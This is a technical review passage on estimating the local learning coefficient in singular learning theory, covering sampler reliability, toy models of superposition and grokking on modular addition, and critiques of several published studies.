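When SGLD computes gradients on small batches, its samples are no longer guaranteed to come from the right distribution. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* therefore compared it with a slower method that uses all the data and corrects for numerical error. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. This validates the use of small batches, but the estimates could not be checked against the true λ, which is unknown for that network.

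Estimates can be checked against a known value in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no ReLU in between. Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. *The Local Learning Coefficient* reports estimates close to that formula for randomly generated networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. Training the network first and sampling around the minimum that SGD found made little difference. The runs needed up to 50,000 steps, of which only the last tenth counted toward the estimate, and the step size had to be retuned for each range of network sizes. Some sampling chains diverged numerically. The comparison is slightly inexact because the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, and the experiment measured the coefficient at a randomly chosen one.

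Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed that gap with a benchmark that generates solutions with different λ within the same linear network. This is closer to the setting of phase transitions, where competing phases share one network. They tested five samplers on models with up to 100 million parameters, and the best was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They note that no theorem explains this success. Existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks that limit when N is above one. Langevin samplers can diverge on such losses.

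In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived λ for two-layer networks that square their hidden inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Estimates can therefore now be checked against a known value in a nonlinear network. Each hidden neuron has d input weights and p output weights, but only d + p − 1 degrees of freedom, because scaling down its output weights can offset scaling up its input weights. With K neurons, λ is K(d + p − 1)/2, up to a ceiling set by the number of distinct functions the network can express. The formula assumes a generic solution, and special solutions can have a lower λ.

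### Low-rank networks, polynomials and autoencoders

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Anish Lakkapragada ran the estimator on three families of small models. The first is a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of width r. Matrices of rank r form a surface of dimension r(200 − r), and theory gives λ as half that, or −0.5r² + 100r. The fitted curve, −0.429r² + 87.3r, has the right shape but is 11–13% too low at every width, ignoring any constant in the fit. At r = 50, it gives about 3,295 instead of 3,750. Too strong a pull toward the trained weights or too short a sampling chain could each explain the gap, but Lakkapragada lists only one setting per experiment, so the results don't show which is responsible.

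The second family is polynomials of degree d, fitted to 500 samples whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, or in a narrower interval. A polynomial has d + 1 coefficients, and different coefficients give different functions, so the model is regular and λ should be (d + 1)/2, or about d/2. The estimates were lower than this, and lowest for the narrowest interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes the model singular, because two polynomials with different coefficients could agree on a short interval.

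They can't, because the difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d zeros and cannot be zero on a whole interval. The true λ is the same for all three intervals.

The estimator explains the shortfall better. On a short interval, the high powers of x are small and similar to one another, so some combinations of coefficients hardly affect the function. The loss rises so slowly in those directions that the estimator's pull toward the trained weights, which has strength γ, limits the sampler before the loss does. If the loss is quadratic, a direction adds ½ · k/(k + γ) to the estimate λ̂, where k is the curvature of nβL in that direction. The contribution is close to ½ only when k is much larger than γ.

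The expected estimate for a cubic can be worked out by hand. A cubic has four coefficients, so λ = 2. With 500 samples, evenly spread inputs, a squared-error loss and γ = 1, the value used in the experiment, the expected estimate is 1.82 for inputs between −1 and 1, and 1.22 for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. This reproduces the shortfall and its growth on narrower intervals in a model with no singularities.

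The calculation also assumes perfect sampling, so the result can be explained without a badly run chain. The main problem is that 500 samples are too few for the estimate to approach the asymptotic λ. On the narrower interval, the flattest direction of the cubic would reach half its full contribution only at about 14,000 samples. Short chains would lower the estimates further. Above degree 499, the polynomial has more than 500 coefficients, but 500 samples can constrain at most 500 combinations of them. At degree 1,000, the estimate therefore couldn't exceed 250, while the true λ is 500.5.

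A low λ̂ can mean that the loss is exactly flat in some directions, or only that it rises slowly in them. Slowly rising directions start to contribute to the free energy as n grows, but exactly flat ones never do.

The third family is autoencoders with a ReLU and a bottleneck of width r. Their estimates rose almost perfectly linearly with r. There is no theoretical value to compare them with, and the parameter count also grows linearly with r, so the fit doesn't show that λ̂ measures more than network size. The sampler ran for 2,000 steps, as it did for the polynomials, but with a step size a hundredth as large, so it could spread out much less.

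### The polygons again

In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues could set estimates beside the exact values they had derived for the six-feature model.

| Solution | Exact λ | λ̂ (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.71 (0.85) |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.91 (1.27) |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.03 (0.59) |

All three estimates are too high. Two exceed 9, half the parameter count, which is the largest value λ can take because a smooth loss rises at most quadratically around a minimum. The estimate for the 5⁺-gon is also higher than the one for the hexagon, although their exact values are equal.

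Errors of this size matter when λ̂ is used to make a prediction. The estimated gap between pentagon and hexagon is 1.32 instead of 1.5. Using 1.32 in the equation that gave a critical sample size of 601, with the same constant, lowers the critical size to about 540. If all ten chains survived for both solutions, one standard error on either side of the estimated gap gives critical sizes from about 430 to 655.

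The estimator was less reliable for the squares, especially those with dead corners. If a step is too large, the chain can move to another solution with lower loss. The average loss may then fall below Lₙ(w*), which makes λ̂ negative. Chen and colleagues found this when they used the same settings for every point: 1,000 samples, 500 steps, ε = 0.001 and γ = 1.

An escaped chain can also produce an estimate that looks reasonable. Suppose that, with 1,000 samples, a chain leaves the standard square, whose loss is 0.111, and stays near the pentagon, whose loss is 0.069. The estimate is then the pentagon's λ of 7 minus 145 times the drop in loss, or about 0.9, while the estimate for the square itself is 5.3. Because 0.9 is positive, its sign doesn't reveal the error, so the losses along the chain have to be checked.

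For their more careful estimates, Chen and colleagues ran ten chains of 10,000 steps at each solution with γ = 0.1. They discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss, and chose step sizes by hand so that most chains passed. The step sizes ranged from 0.0000005 for the flattest squares to 0.00005 for the pentagon and hexagon. Choosing them this way introduces a bias, because small steps explore less and tend to lower the estimate, and the solutions with the lowest estimates had the smallest steps. They report that the estimates were also in the correct order under the uniform settings, where differences in step size can't explain the order. However, they had no derived values for most of these squares, so they had little to check the order against.

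### Points that are not minima

The learning coefficient λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss. If w* is not a minimum, the nearby parameter settings with loss at most ε above L(w*) include a region of lower loss. The volume of these settings doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so there is no exponent to measure, although the algorithm still returns a number.

If the loss has a constant slope s, the sampler moves downhill until the pull back toward its starting point, which has strength γ, balances the slope. The estimate λ̂ is then −(nβs)²/γ. With 1,000 samples and a slope of 0.01, this is −2.1 for γ = 1 and −0.21 for γ = 10. The slope's contribution therefore depends on γ, which isn't part of the theory, and it adds to the contribution from curvature. Researchers who track λ̂ during training compute it at sloped points like this whenever the network is moving between plateaus, so the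 values on a plateau are more trustworthy than those in the middle of a drop.

### Choosing settings before seeing the result

*The Local Learning Coefficient* recommends first tuning the step size so that the slower sampler's check for numerical error would accept 90–95% of steps. If the acceptance rate is below that range, the steps should be smaller, though the paper's text mistakenly says larger. The paper also recommends lengthening the chain until the loss stops rising, discarding everything before that point, and keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong.

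These checks use only the chain, so a researcher can apply them before knowing whether λ̂ will jump at a transition, and then leave the settings alone. Tuning the settings until the curve jumps where expected removes most of the test's value, because the step size alone can shift an estimate by more than the 1.5 difference between the pentagon and the hexagon. Even with fixed settings, only relative values may be usable. In its experiments on an image classifier, where the true λ is unknown, *The Local Learning Coefficient* compares only estimates made with identical sampler settings.

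Chen and colleagues used the same settings throughout their training runs because they couldn't predict which critical point a run would visit. This kept the measurement independent of the outcome but led to the negative estimates. Choosing step sizes by hand removed the negative values, but only for solutions they had already identified.

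## The complexity of memorising and generalising solutions to modular addition

If grokking resembles the switch between polygons, the memorising and generalising solutions should differ in λ, and we should be able to work out which is lower before training a network. A simple count suggests that λ grows like p² for the memorising solution and like p for the generalising one. The table for addition modulo p has p² entries, and a network that memorises must constrain its weights for every entry it has seen, whereas one that uses the structure of addition needs only a few numbers per symbol.

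Networks that grok addition modulo p place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo p, because a full turn returns to the same point. The part of a network that does this for one frequency is called a circuit, and networks usually learn several.

### Measurements on true and random tables

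Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, checked the count at a weekend hackathon. They trained one-layer networks on addition tables for five primes p and used SGLD to estimate the learning coefficient λ̂ of the trained networks, averaging five runs per prime. The estimates were very close to linear in p, with a slope of about 8.

They give a theoretical minimum of 4p for this architecture. They leave the derivation to another post, but giving each of the p input symbols and each of the p output symbols two coordinates on a circle yields 4p. They had expected theory and measurement to differ by more than a factor of ten, so they were pleased by a factor of two. They suggest that the difference arises because the low-loss region around a trained network consists of parameter settings that run at least two circuits. They proposed this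 after seeing the slope, and all of their networks had learned at least four circuits.

Panickssery and Vaintrob write the volume law with an exponent of d/2 and call d the learning coefficient, so their 4p is an effective number of parameters and corresponds to λ = 2p in the usual convention. If the estimator returned λ in the usual convention, 8p is four times the minimum. The choice of convention doesn't affect the comparison between memorising and generalising networks, because the same estimator was used for both.

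To get networks that could only memorise, they trained the same architecture on random tables whose only constraint was commutativity, meaning that the entry for (a, b) equals the entry for (b, a). They used table sizes p in multiples of five up to 40 and considered the results reliable for p from 5 to 25. In that range λ̂ was almost exactly 0.8p² plus a constant. The training set was 80% of the table, so 0.8p² is the number of entries the network had to store.

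That match is less clean than it looks, because the number of entries alone doesn't determine which number λ̂ should have matched. Addition is commutative, so most values appear twice in the table, and 80% of the cells of a 25 × 25 table contain 500 entries but only about 308 different facts. A network that stores both orders of a pair separately would need to store 500, and one that treats them alike would need to store about 308.

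The quadratic growth also has to stop, because λ cannot exceed half the parameter count at an ordinary minimum, and the parameter count of these networks grows only linearly in p. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the quadratic fit got worse above p = 25, and they expected larger networks to restore it.

Ignoring the constant, 8p and 0.8p² cross at p = 10. At p = 25 the estimate is about 500 for a memorising network and about 200 for a generalising one. The measurements therefore give the same ranking as the simple count, and the theory could have predicted the difference between linear and quadratic growth. However, the evidence for the ranking at equal p is thin, because 23 is the only prime in the trusted range for random tables that also appears among the addition tables.

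These networks were also trained on different tables, whereas SLT compares two phases of one model on the same data. A random table is a reasonable stand-in if a network that memorises addition ignores the structure of addition completely, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Several circuits with the complexity of one

At p = 53, the largest prime considered, training runs produced networks with between four and seven circuits. The estimates for all of these networks were within about 10% of each other, although one would expect seven circuits to need more precise weights than four.

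Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this by redundancy. If one circuit is enough for low loss, the others can deteriorate without much harm. The set of good parameters is then like the cross where the loss w₁²w₂² is zero, with one arm for each circuit that is enough by itself. λ is the same at the centre of that cross as on its arms, so having more circuits doesn't add complexity. Measures based on curvature would instead count either no dimensions or a number that grows with the number of circuits, depending on the threshold.

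They also list reasons to doubt this. The loss of a network with several circuits is much lower than it would be if the circuits were interchangeable, so the circuits do help each other. They also expect the result to hold only for moderate regularisation (a penalty on large weights, such as weight decay). Under strong regularisation, circuits are small and each should add to λ̂, and they expect the estimate to break down when regularisation is weak. They found the constant λ̂ surprising at the time, and the theory explains it only in retrospect.

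### Counting directions in a quadratic network

With an exact formula, we could rank the solutions without sampling. Cullen and colleagues derived one for two-layer squaring networks that covers modular addition. The input is a pair of one-hot vectors of length p, so each hidden neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights.

They treat the network's function as a sum with one term for each neuron. The functions a single neuron can compute form a curved surface in the space of functions. A network with K neurons computes the sum of K points on that surface, and the set of all such sums is called a secant variety. The loss depends only on the sum, so it rises only when a change in the weights changes the sum. The dimension of the secant variety is the number of independent directions in which the sum can change, and λ is half that dimension.

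Each neuron adds 3p − 1 directions, one fewer than its 3p weights. If the neurons are in general position, meaning that no two of them move the sum in overlapping ways, a network with K active neurons has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Cullen and colleagues use this formula for the late stage of training, when the hidden layer has learned features suited to the task.

For the early stage they use a different picture, called the lazy regime. The hidden layer stays close to its random starting weights and the output layer fits the data on top of it. They freeze the hidden layer, so that only the pK output weights count. λ is then p/2 times the number of linearly independent features that the K hidden neurons produce. They bound this number and get, for widths well below p²,

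p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence for the lazy picture. It tracks the network's tangent kernel, which describes how small changes to the weights affect the outputs and stays constant in the lazy regime. In the experiments, the kernel barely changed until the network had fit the training data, and then it changed drastically. The paper also proves that a lazy network cannot generalise on modular addition unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples. Training from random weights treats the symbols as interchangeable, so the true addition table is as hard for a network with fixed features to learn as any table with shuffled labels.

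### The formulas rank the solutions backwards

Cullen and colleagues show training curves for a network with p = 53 and K = 1,024. Putting those numbers into the formulas gives the following.

| Count | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons active | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Half the parameter count | 3pK/2 | 81,408 |

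At face value, the generalising solution is at least three times as complex as the memorising one, whereas the paper's abstract describes a move from a basin with higher λ to one with lower λ. The λ of the generalising solution is also within 1% of half the parameter count, so in this case the formula hardly improves on classical parameter counting.

The lazy λ of the memorising solution is exactly pK/2, or 27,136, which is the top of the range. A hidden neuron with weight s on the symbol a in the first position and weight t on the symbol b in the second outputs, after squaring, (s + t)² at the table cell (a, b), s² along the rest of that row and t² along the rest of that column. Subtracting the output of a neuron with weights s and −t leaves only 4st at the cell (a, b). Squared neurons can therefore single out any of the p² cells, and K random ones produce K independent features as long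 as K is at most p².

The generalising value, however, is too high. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the table, which has p² cells with p outputs each, or 148,877 numbers for p = 53. At most that many directions can affect the loss, so this way of counting cannot give a λ above half that number, about 74,438. The ceiling that Cullen and colleagues state is higher because it allows for arbitrary inputs. Even with the lower ceiling, the generalising solution's λ is still well above the memorising solution's.

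The ranking is wrong because the two formulas count different weights. The lazy formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts p weights per neuron, while the late formula counts both layers and gets 3p − 1, so any solution would look simpler under the lazy formula.

Cullen and colleagues give a partial answer by replacing K in the late formula with the effective width, the number of neurons whose output weights are not all zero. For the network above, the generalising λ then falls below 27,136 if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons are active. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that quadratic networks with small weights can solve the task at every width from 8p (424 here) upwards. With 424 active neurons the formula gives 33,496, which is still too high. The proof does not set a minimum width, so solutions with fewer neurons may exist.

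The effective width doesn't solve the problem, however, because inactive neurons still add to λ. An inactive neuron's input weights can change without effect, but moving any of its p output weights away from zero changes the function, unless its input weights are zero or other neurons already supply the same feature. With random input weights, each inactive neuron therefore adds p/2 to λ, the same amount the lazy formula assigns to every neuron. With 100 active neurons the corrected total is about 32,400, and it stays above the lazy value of 27,136 for any number of active neurons.

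Cullen and colleagues also measured trained networks of different widths K. All of them generalised, and the final λ̂ grew in proportion to K. They conclude that a wide network is not a small solution with redundant neurons added, since they expect redundant neurons to leave λ unchanged. But inactive neurons can add to λ, so a small solution with inactive neurons would also have a λ that grows with the width, which weakens their inference.

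### Counting the same weights in both solutions

A fair comparison freezes the hidden layer in both solutions. For each solution, λ is then p/2 times the number of independent features, so λ for the memorising solution is 27,136, as before.

Suppose that the generalising network uses five frequencies and that each hidden neuron responds to only one of them. The neuron computes a cosine of the first number's angle plus a cosine of the second's, and squares the sum. Whatever the phases and amplitudes, the result is a combination of nine functions:

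- a constant
- the cosine and sine of twice the first angle, and of twice the second angle
- the four products of a cosine or sine of one angle with a cosine or sine of the other

The five frequencies share the constant feature, so together they span 41 independent features, however many neurons there are. λ is therefore 41 × 53/2, or about 1,087, which is 25 times lower than for the memorising solution. It grows linearly with p and doesn't depend on the width.

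This ranking requires no sampling, and it agrees with the simple count at the start. However, its premise came from researchers who found the frequencies by examining trained networks. SLT does not imply that a network will use five frequencies or that each neuron will respond to only one. The count grows by about 70% between four and seven frequencies, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates hardly changed. The count leaves out the redundancy between circuits, and their network had a different architecture.

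The general-position assumption in the late formula fails for such a solution because hundreds of neurons that share five frequencies affect the function in heavily overlapping ways. In a real network, though, the frequencies are never perfectly clean, and strictly speaking the smallest irregularity restores all 1,024 independent features. Panickssery and Vaintrob make the same point about λ in general. As an exact limit, λ is informative only for idealised networks that never occur in practice, and the estimate is useful because the sampler measures the loss with limited resolution.

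Another problem with the lazy formula is that Cullen and colleagues assume the frozen-layer solution fits the full table, whereas a memorising solution gets the unseen entries wrong. With a random hidden layer, an exact fit to all 2,809 entries would require at least 2,809 neurons. The formula still gives the right count for the curvature of the loss in the output weights, but the theorem describes a solution that gets every entry in the table right.

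### How λ̂ grows with width

Panickssery and Vaintrob also varied the size of their networks. The largest had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but its λ̂ was only slightly higher, as expected of a measure that ignores redundant parameters. Cullen and colleagues, however, found that λ̂ grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

Part of the difference may come from the networks, since the two groups used different architectures and training procedures. A short run at a high learning rate could leave the extra neurons in a different state than 100,000 epochs with weight decay. The sampler could also be responsible. Cullen and colleagues set nβ to 30, whereas the usual choice for their 1,124 training entries would be about 160, and used a localisation strength of γ = 5. When they varied γ and the step size on one trained network, λ̂ changed by orders of magnitude,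 so they keep the settings fixed and interpret the absolute values only up to an unknown scale.

Those absolute values can be checked against an upper limit on λ̂. With squared-error loss, 1,124 training entries with 53 outputs each can constrain at most 59,572 directions in parameter space. If the loss is close to quadratic where the sampler moves, λ̂ can't exceed half of that, or about 29,800. The same limit kept the estimate for a polynomial of degree 1,000 from exceeding 250. The late formula exceeds this limit at a width of about 377, so no estimate from the training data could have confirmed the predicted 80,896 for the network with 1,024 neurons.

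Proportional growth in both p and K is weak support for the formula, because the parameter count, 3pK, grows the same way. The random tables make the hackathon result more informative, because networks of the same architecture had different estimates depending on what they had learned.

### Why there is no critical sample size

The posterior could switch from pentagon to hexagon because the pentagon had the lower λ and the hexagon the lower loss. Memorising and generalising solutions don't have this trade-off. The generalising solution has the lower loss over the whole table, because the memorising one fails on entries it has not seen. If the generalising solution also has the lower λ, both terms of the free energy favour it at every n, and only the constant c could favour memorising at small n. Neither study calculates c for these solutions, but generalising networks tend to have smaller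 weights, so the prior would favour them too.

Yet the amount of data clearly matters. As noted earlier, Nanda observed that a network with slightly too little data only memorises. The memorising solution's λ rises with n because every new training entry has to go into the lookup table, which the simple comparison leaves out. In the random-table experiments, λ̂ rose by about one for each entry stored. The generalising solution already covers the new entry, so its λ doesn't rise.

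The size of the effect can also be estimated from the free energy, which equals the total surprise of a Bayesian learner who predicts the training labels one after another. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A learner who only keeps a lookup table gives the correct label of each new entry probability 1/p, so each entry adds log p. For p = 53, the total after n distinct entries is 3.97n. The total for the generalising phase is roughly λ log n. With λ = 424, the slope Panickssery and Vaintrob measured, the two are equal at about 700 entries, a quarter of the table. If their figure is in the other convention and λ is 212, they are equal at about 306 entries, or 11%.

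These numbers are rough because they leave out the constant and use a formula for large n where n is barely larger than λ. They do show a possible crossing, in which the posterior favours memorising on a small part of the table and generalising on a larger part, because the penalty for memorising is proportional to n and the penalty for generalising grows like log n.

If the generalising λ is proportional to p, the training set size above which the posterior favours generalising grows roughly in proportion to p. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that regularised quadratic networks trained to classify the answers generalise from a number of examples that grows like p^(5/3), up to logarithmic factors, and their experiments with primes up to 613 supported the same rate. As p grows, gradient descent would then need increasingly more data than the Bayesian estimate, and the posterior would favour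 generalising on training sets too small for these networks to learn to generalise.

The crossing from memorising to generalising differs from the textbook Bayesian transition in two ways. First, the loss and λ both fall, whereas in the textbook case the loss falls and λ rises, as when the posterior in the superposition model moves from one polygon to the next. Second, the textbook formula compares two fixed regions of parameter space, but the memorising solution moves as the training set grows. For example, the lookup table for 1,000 entries is in a different place from the one for 500.

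The grokking that Power and colleagues saw is even further from the textbook case, because n was fixed throughout the run. If the posterior prefers the generalising solution at that n, it does so from the first step, and the delay reflects how long training takes to get there. One speaker in the published discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* argues that if the generalising basin is large, training will drift into it and produce what looks like grokking, so the existence of a transition is "kind of obvious". On this view, the learning coefficient helps to explain which solution training reaches, but not when it gets there.

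In their abstract, Cullen and colleagues use λ to rank the basins by statistical preference, and separately attribute the transition during training to the dynamics of optimisation. They are less careful about this distinction later, when they say that stochastic optimisation favours regions of lower λ and conclude that grokking is a phase transition between the basins. They list the lack of a theory connecting the posterior to SGD among their limitations.

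In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They rounded its weights to four levels, cut the matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and scored each block by how often small random programs produce it, with rarer blocks scoring higher. The score stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply as it began to generalise. In the final network, they could skip layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. They connect this to SLT by noting that posterior mass concentrates on solutions with low λ as the sample size grows, but their experiment increased the number of training steps, from 100 to 100,000, instead of the sample size. The drop supports the claim that generalising weights are simpler than memorising ones, but the score is not a measurement of λ, and the free energy formula did not predict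 the drop.

Comparing only two solutions may be too coarse. A post on *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* instead uses a spectrum of local learning coefficients, from memorising to generalising, with modular addition as a test case. A spectrum describes a network with four to seven circuits, some of them dispensable, better than a single λ does.

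## The learning coefficient during training

Researchers can rank two finished solutions by estimating λ̂ after training, but transitions happen during training. They therefore also estimate λ̂ at many points in a run and compare its curve with the loss curve. In the superposition model, λ̂ usually rises when the loss drops. In grokking, most published curves show λ̂ falling as the network generalises.

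### Staircases in the superposition model

Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature model by SGD in two sets of experiments. In the first, they drew 1,000 training samples and started each run at a square with a little random noise added to the weights. They trained for 4,500 passes through the data and estimated λ̂ every 30 passes. In the second, they started 400 runs from parameter settings drawn from the posterior at a sample size of 100, and trained each for 5,000 passes on 1,000 samples.

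In both sets the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped abruptly. The plateaus matched solutions from Chen and colleagues' list of critical points. In their main example run, the network first settled at a square with one dead corner and positive biases on both ignored features (exact loss 0.153), then at a square with four working corners and one positive bias (0.104), and finally at a pentagon (0.069). Each time the loss dropped, λ̂ jumped up, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

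The match between plateaus and critical points is good evidence that the list of critical points is nearly complete, but it isn't evidence for SLT. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so any method that follows gradients slows down near one. SLT adds the second staircase, in which the learning coefficient rises as the loss falls. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on deep linear networks that had found a similar pattern. Training learns the largest components of a task first and adds smaller ones later, so complexity grows as the loss falls.

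The starting points of the runs made rising staircases more likely. Chen and colleagues started near a square so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early, which makes transitions easier to see. The 400 runs also began at low complexity, because the posterior at 100 samples favours simple solutions with high loss. When a run starts near the lowest complexity, its complexity has little room to fall.

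The second choice was which runs to show. Of the runs from 30 random seeds, Chen and colleagues plot in their appendix all seven that had a transition. That is a reasonable way to illustrate transitions, and they state it openly, but these plots can't show whether λ̂ sometimes jumps when the loss stays flat. The plot of the 400 runs is a better check, since nobody picked those runs for their transitions. It also shows that plateaus with lower loss have higher λ̂.

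The staircases line up only roughly in time. Chen and colleagues smoothed λ̂ over six successive estimates, which span 150 passes through the data, or 7,500 training steps. A lead or lag much shorter than that would not show up.

### Testing the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on these staircases, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition. One can test this for a particular transition by checking whether the free energies of the two phases cross at some sample size n.

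A dynamical transition lowers the loss, so if the constants are equal, a crossing requires λ to rise. The hypothesis therefore amounts to the claim that training doesn't move a network to a solution that is both more accurate and simpler, except where differences in the constants matter.

Chen and colleagues list eight dynamical transitions. Six of them lead from one square to another in which a working corner replaces a dead one, so the network represents one more feature and the loss falls by 7/144, or about 0.049. The other two involve the pentagon. The table lists them alongside the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the best-confirmed Bayesian transition in the model.

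| Transition | Drop in loss | Rise in λ | Critical sample size | Seen in SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square to square (six cases) | 0.049 each | Estimated only | Low, and uncertain for two cases | Yes |
| Square with one positive bias to pentagon | 0.035 | About 2 | About 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon to 5⁺-gon | 0.007 | 1.5 | About 1,600 | Yes |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.021 | 1.5 | About 600 | No |

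Chen and colleagues conclude that six of the eight dynamical transitions probably have antecedents. Their analysis is inconclusive for the other two, which are square-to-square cases. In those two, the crossing would come at a very small n, where neither the formula nor their sampling is reliable. With their assumed constants, it would come at about 50 samples if λ rises by 0.5, and at about 105 if λ rises by 1.

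None of the eight moves contradicts the hypothesis, but this is a mild test. For the squares, it depends on λ̂ values from a sampler whose step sizes Chen and colleagues chose by hand. Only the move from pentagon to 5⁺-gon has a derived λ for both its start and its end.

The order of the transitions gives a more demanding test. As noted earlier, if training follows the posterior's order, the loss must fall by less per unit of added complexity at each step. All the square-to-square steps lower the loss by the same amount, so λ̂ would have to rise by more at each successive one. SGD does not guarantee this, but every chain of transitions satisfies the condition in the estimates that Chen and colleagues plot. The chain in their main example satisfies it by the smallest margin, because the critical sample sizes for reaching and leaving the square with one positive bias are close together.

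### What the posterior favours at 1,000 samples

We can't infer from a crossing at some n what the posterior favours at n = 1,000, the value used in the SGD runs. SGD and the posterior can be compared on the three transitions that involve the pentagon, and they agree on only one.

- SGD moved from the square with one positive bias to the pentagon. The crossing is at about 380 samples, so the posterior at 1,000 favours the pentagon too.
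- SGD moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon. By the formula, the posterior at 1,000 samples still favours the pentagon by about 30 to 1. This margin depends on the constant, and it shrinks to about 2 to 1 if the constant includes the limited range of the pentagon's free directions.
- SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior samples favoured the hexagon from 600 or 700 samples upwards.

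The last case doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is that dynamical transitions have corresponding Bayesian ones, not that the reverse holds. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon may be possible but unlikely at each SGD step. The case still limits how useful the posterior is as a guide to training, because someone who knew only the free energies would have expected these runs to end at a hexagon.

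In the second case, the antecedent of the move to the 5⁺-gon is a swap in the ranking of two solutions at about 1,600 samples, when the hexagon already has more than 100 million times the posterior weight of either of them. Chen and colleagues count this swap because they define a transition as any change in the ranking of two phases, even if both have negligible weight. This definition makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, and no practical amount of posterior sampling could confirm an antecedent like this one.

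A simpler account fits all three cases. SGD moves to a solution with lower loss when there is an easy downhill path to it, and the complexity term has no direct effect. In this model, the solutions with lower loss mostly have higher λ, so λ̂ rises as SGD moves toward them.

### Estimates during grokking

In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ̂ at 25 evenly spaced checkpoints while a network learned addition modulo 53. They report that λ̂ correlated closely with the loss on unseen entries, even though they computed λ̂ from the training entries alone. A second network gave a similar curve.

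Few of these checkpoints are minima of the loss, so Panickssery and Vaintrob prevented the sampler from moving along the gradient at its starting point. This removes the initial slope, but the sampler can still encounter a slope after it moves. They call the result an ad hoc extension of the complexity measure. They report getting the "best results" with this restriction and an adjusted temperature, which suggests that they chose the method partly by looking at the curves.

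A reader of the post questioned whether the λ̂ curve shows the transition at all. The test loss rose for the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, and the reader could not find a corresponding point in λ̂. λ̂ did begin to climb more steeply around then, but the reader thought the falling training loss could explain this.

The objection is strong. λ̂ comes out too low when estimated on a slope, so it rises towards its proper value as training converges, whether or not the network is learning to generalise. These networks also generalised early, as Panickssery and Vaintrob point out, so the training loss was still settling when the test loss began to fall. Without a long gap between fitting the training data and generalising, we can't separate their effects using the curve. In the reader's description, λ̂ also rises as the test loss falls, which is the opposite of what the comparison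 between memorising and generalising networks would suggest.

Stan van Wingerden built on this experiment and published a notebook with the code, including how he chose the sampler's settings. In his plot, λ̂ follows the test loss closely through training. He calls this unsurprising in one sense, because in Watanabe's theory the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data is λ/n to leading order. He also finds it surprising, because SGD isn't Bayesian learning, more training steps are not more samples, and the Bayesian error isn't the same as test loss.

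The λ/n formula also doesn't fully account for his plot. At a fixed n, the formula makes the error proportional to λ. In the hackathon experiments at p = 25, the estimates of λ for memorising and generalising networks differed by a factor of about 2.5, but test loss in grokking changes far more than that, from worse than guessing to nearly zero. The formula applies to a posterior that has already concentrated around the best solution, and a memorising network is far from that solution. Most of its test loss comes from having the wrong function, which λ/n leaves out. The similar shapes of the two curves are therefore an empirical finding that the formula motivates but doesn't imply.

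Cullen and colleagues produced the largest set of curves. They trained a quadratic network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds, and plotted the averages. The network fitted the training entries almost at once, but its validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. λ̂ rose to a peak during this delay, then fell as validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. λ̂ kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off, then reached a plateau. An estimate of the curvature of the loss also peaked before the network generalised, but rose again at the end. A change in training accuracy can't account for the drop in λ̂, because the network fits the training data long before it generalises.

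Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tracked λ̂ alongside an effective number of features. To compute this number, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's activity into many components of which few are active at a time, and measured each component's share of the total activity. If the activity is spread evenly over 50 components, the effective number is 50, and it is lower if a few components dominate. On addition modulo 53, the number dropped sharply when the network generalised, at around epoch 60. λ̂ rose early and then declined smoothly, with no sharp change at that point.

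Bereska and colleagues report a correlation of 0.908 between λ̂ and the feature count. Two curves that both start high and end low will correlate strongly whatever they measure, and successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent observations, so the small p-value means little. The difference in the curves' shapes is more informative. If λ̂ measured a sudden change of solution, it should have dropped at least as sharply as the feature count.

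### Whether λ̂ moves before the test loss

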